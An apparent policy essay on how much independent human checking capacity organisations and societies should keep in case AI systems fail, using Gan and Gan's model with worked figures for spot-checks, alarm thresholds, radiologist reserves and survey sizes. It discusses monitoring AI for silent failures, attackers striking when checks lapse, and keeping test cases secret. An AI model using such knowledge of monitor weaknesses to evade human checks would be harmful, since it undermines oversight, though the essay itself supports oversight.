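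Some skills can be practised in better ways. A radiologist can write down an opinion of a scan before seeing the AI's, so the patient gets both. This takes extra time but, unlike degrading the AI's advice, doesn't make any patient's care worse. Simulators can also help, and Gan and Gan cite a review of medical training that found they worked better than traditional teaching for specific skills. But an endoscopist can't easily examine each patient twice, and a simulator may not include the unusual cases that turn up in real work.

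Some checkers aren't good enough to be worth the money. If people miss most errors even when they are well practised, as the *BMJ*'s reviewers did, a second, different check may protect the public better than keeping a reserve of human checkers.

An organisation may also manage without a human reserve. A bank can stop lending for a week when its AI fails, a tax office can postpone its audits, and a firm can hire outside experts. Gan and Gan accept that in such cases the reserve can be small or zero.

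Staff can also flag more cases during a failure. In the illustration with the strong checker, they catch 21.5% of errors when it first fails if they're allowed to flag 5% of good cases, and 50.6% if they're allowed to flag 20%. For 1,000 recommendations that include 20 errors, they would catch about 10 errors instead of 4, but would hold up 196 good recommendations instead of 49. Those delays may be acceptable for loan applications, but much less so for ambulances.

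Letting a skill lapse can therefore be sensible when failures are obvious, the decision can wait, and someone elsewhere still has the skill. The US Navy's five years without celestial navigation training seem to have done little lasting damage for roughly these reasons.

### When errors are silent or irreversible

Most of these alternatives rely on someone knowing that the AI has failed. If the failure is silent, a bank won't know to stop lending or call in outside experts. Gan and Gan's reserve calculation also begins only when people recognise the failure. So an organisation that worries about silent failures has to keep its reserve staff checking some of the AI's work continuously, even when everything seems fine.

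The more skilled those people are, the sooner they are likely to notice a problem. Suppose that an AI system's error rate rises from 1% to 5%, and that staff check 200 random cases a month without its help. Staff who catch half of the errors would find about one a month before the rise and about five after it. If they raise an alarm whenever they find at least four, they have about a 74% chance of noticing the change in the first month. Staff who catch only one error in five would have about a 32% chance, even if they raised the alarm at three. Either group would raise a false alarm in fewer than 2% of ordinary months.

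Discovering a mistake late matters little if it is easy to correct, such as overcharging customers who can get refunds, but it matters a great deal if a doctor has removed a healthy organ or a government has started a war. People also can't learn to avoid such serious mistakes by trial and error, because the first one may already do too much harm.

Delay is the best alternative for many irreversible decisions. For example, a surgeon can often wait for a second opinion. But sometimes waiting is irreversible too. If an AI system advises a government that no attack is coming, doing nothing for a week amounts to accepting the advice. Consulting a second AI system might not help, because it might make the same mistake.

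The case for a floor is strongest when somebody might cause errors on purpose. An attacker who knows that a check has just failed can strike at once. In the illustration, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors on average, but 78.5% when the checker fails after a long period of working. Minimising expected cost gives little weight to that moment. A floor at least limits how weak the organisation can be when it comes.

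With human skill alone, though, the organisation would need 15.5 units of skill to catch 99% of attempts with 5% false alarms, more than six times what it keeps with the medium checker. Allowing 20% false alarms would reduce this to 9.8. Gan and Gan conclude that delay, a second check or suspending the service would then have to provide more of the protection. An attacker could also choose a kind of error that nobody had planned for, or make more attempts than people could inspect.

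### From one organisation to a society

No one appears to have published a figure for how much checking capacity a whole society should keep. Gan and Gan's calculation covers a single organisation, and the EU's law sets no amount. Any national number today would be a guess, but it's possible to work out what the number depends on.

A society can't simply add up the reserves of skilled people that its organisations would choose. Suppose 100 hospitals each plan to call the same 20 specialists if their AI fails. The plan works for any one hospital, but if all 100 use the same AI system and it fails, they will all call on the same day. Each hospital also has a reason to let the others pay for training. A government therefore has a stronger reason to set a minimum reserve in fields where most organisations use the same system.

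Keeping independent human capability in every skill would be far too expensive. The best candidates are fields where mistakes are hard to notice and hard to undo, where skilled people still catch errors that machines miss, and where training takes years. These probably include parts of medicine, military warning, the safety of large structures, and official statistics. AI testing belongs on the list too, because everyone else relies on the results. Routine accounting probably doesn't, since people can relearn it from books.

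How many people a field needs depends mostly on what they would have to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system reads all of a country's 10 million medical scans a year, and a radiologist can read 10,000 a year without it. The country has 50 groups of hospitals, and each wants people to check 200 random scans a month. Training new radiologists takes four years, and 10% of the existing ones leave each year. The table shows how many radiologists the country would need at the start, calculated with Gan and Gan's rule.

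| What people must be able to do | Scans a year | Radiologists needed | Needed at the start to last until new ones qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot-check the AI | 120,000 | 12 | 17 |
| Read the most urgent fifth if the AI fails | 2 million | 200 | 275 |
| Read everything if the AI fails | 10 million | 1,000 | 1,372 |

In this example, noticing that the AI has gone wrong takes very few people, but replacing it takes more than 80 times as many. A government that asks only for "human oversight" hasn't decided which of these it wants. The middle option may be the most sensible for medicine, because patients with urgent problems need care right away, while many others can wait.

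Those 275 radiologists would also need practice. If each read 1,000 scans a year unaided, together they would read 275,000, or just under 3% of the total, and it would take about a tenth of each person's time. If the scans were a random sample, this would also more than cover the 120,000 spot-checks, so the same work could keep people skilled and test the AI. The country would have to use planted errors to find out whether 1,000 scans a year is enough practice.

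The number might still be too low for other reasons. The reserve has to include people who can teach, and it should be spread across several hospitals so that one closure doesn't end it. Going by Henrich's model, a hard skill may also decline if too few people are learning it, though nobody knows how few is too few in a modern profession.

People need separate data as well. Suppose an AI model estimates unemployment at 4% when the true rate is 5%. A random survey of about 3,200 people in the labour force would have an 80% chance of revealing the mistake, if everyone answered honestly. That is much cheaper than a full official survey, so, as with the radiologists, finding out that the AI is wrong costs much less than doing its work. But the smaller survey would only show that the national figure was wrong. To check each of 50 regions in the same way, the government would need about 160,000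 answers.

Other fields need up-to-date collections of independently confirmed cases. Someone has to keep part of each collection secret, because an AI system trained on the cases used to test it would look better than it is. People also need tools that still work when the AI fails, including another way to open medical scans if the same company supplies both the AI and the viewing software.
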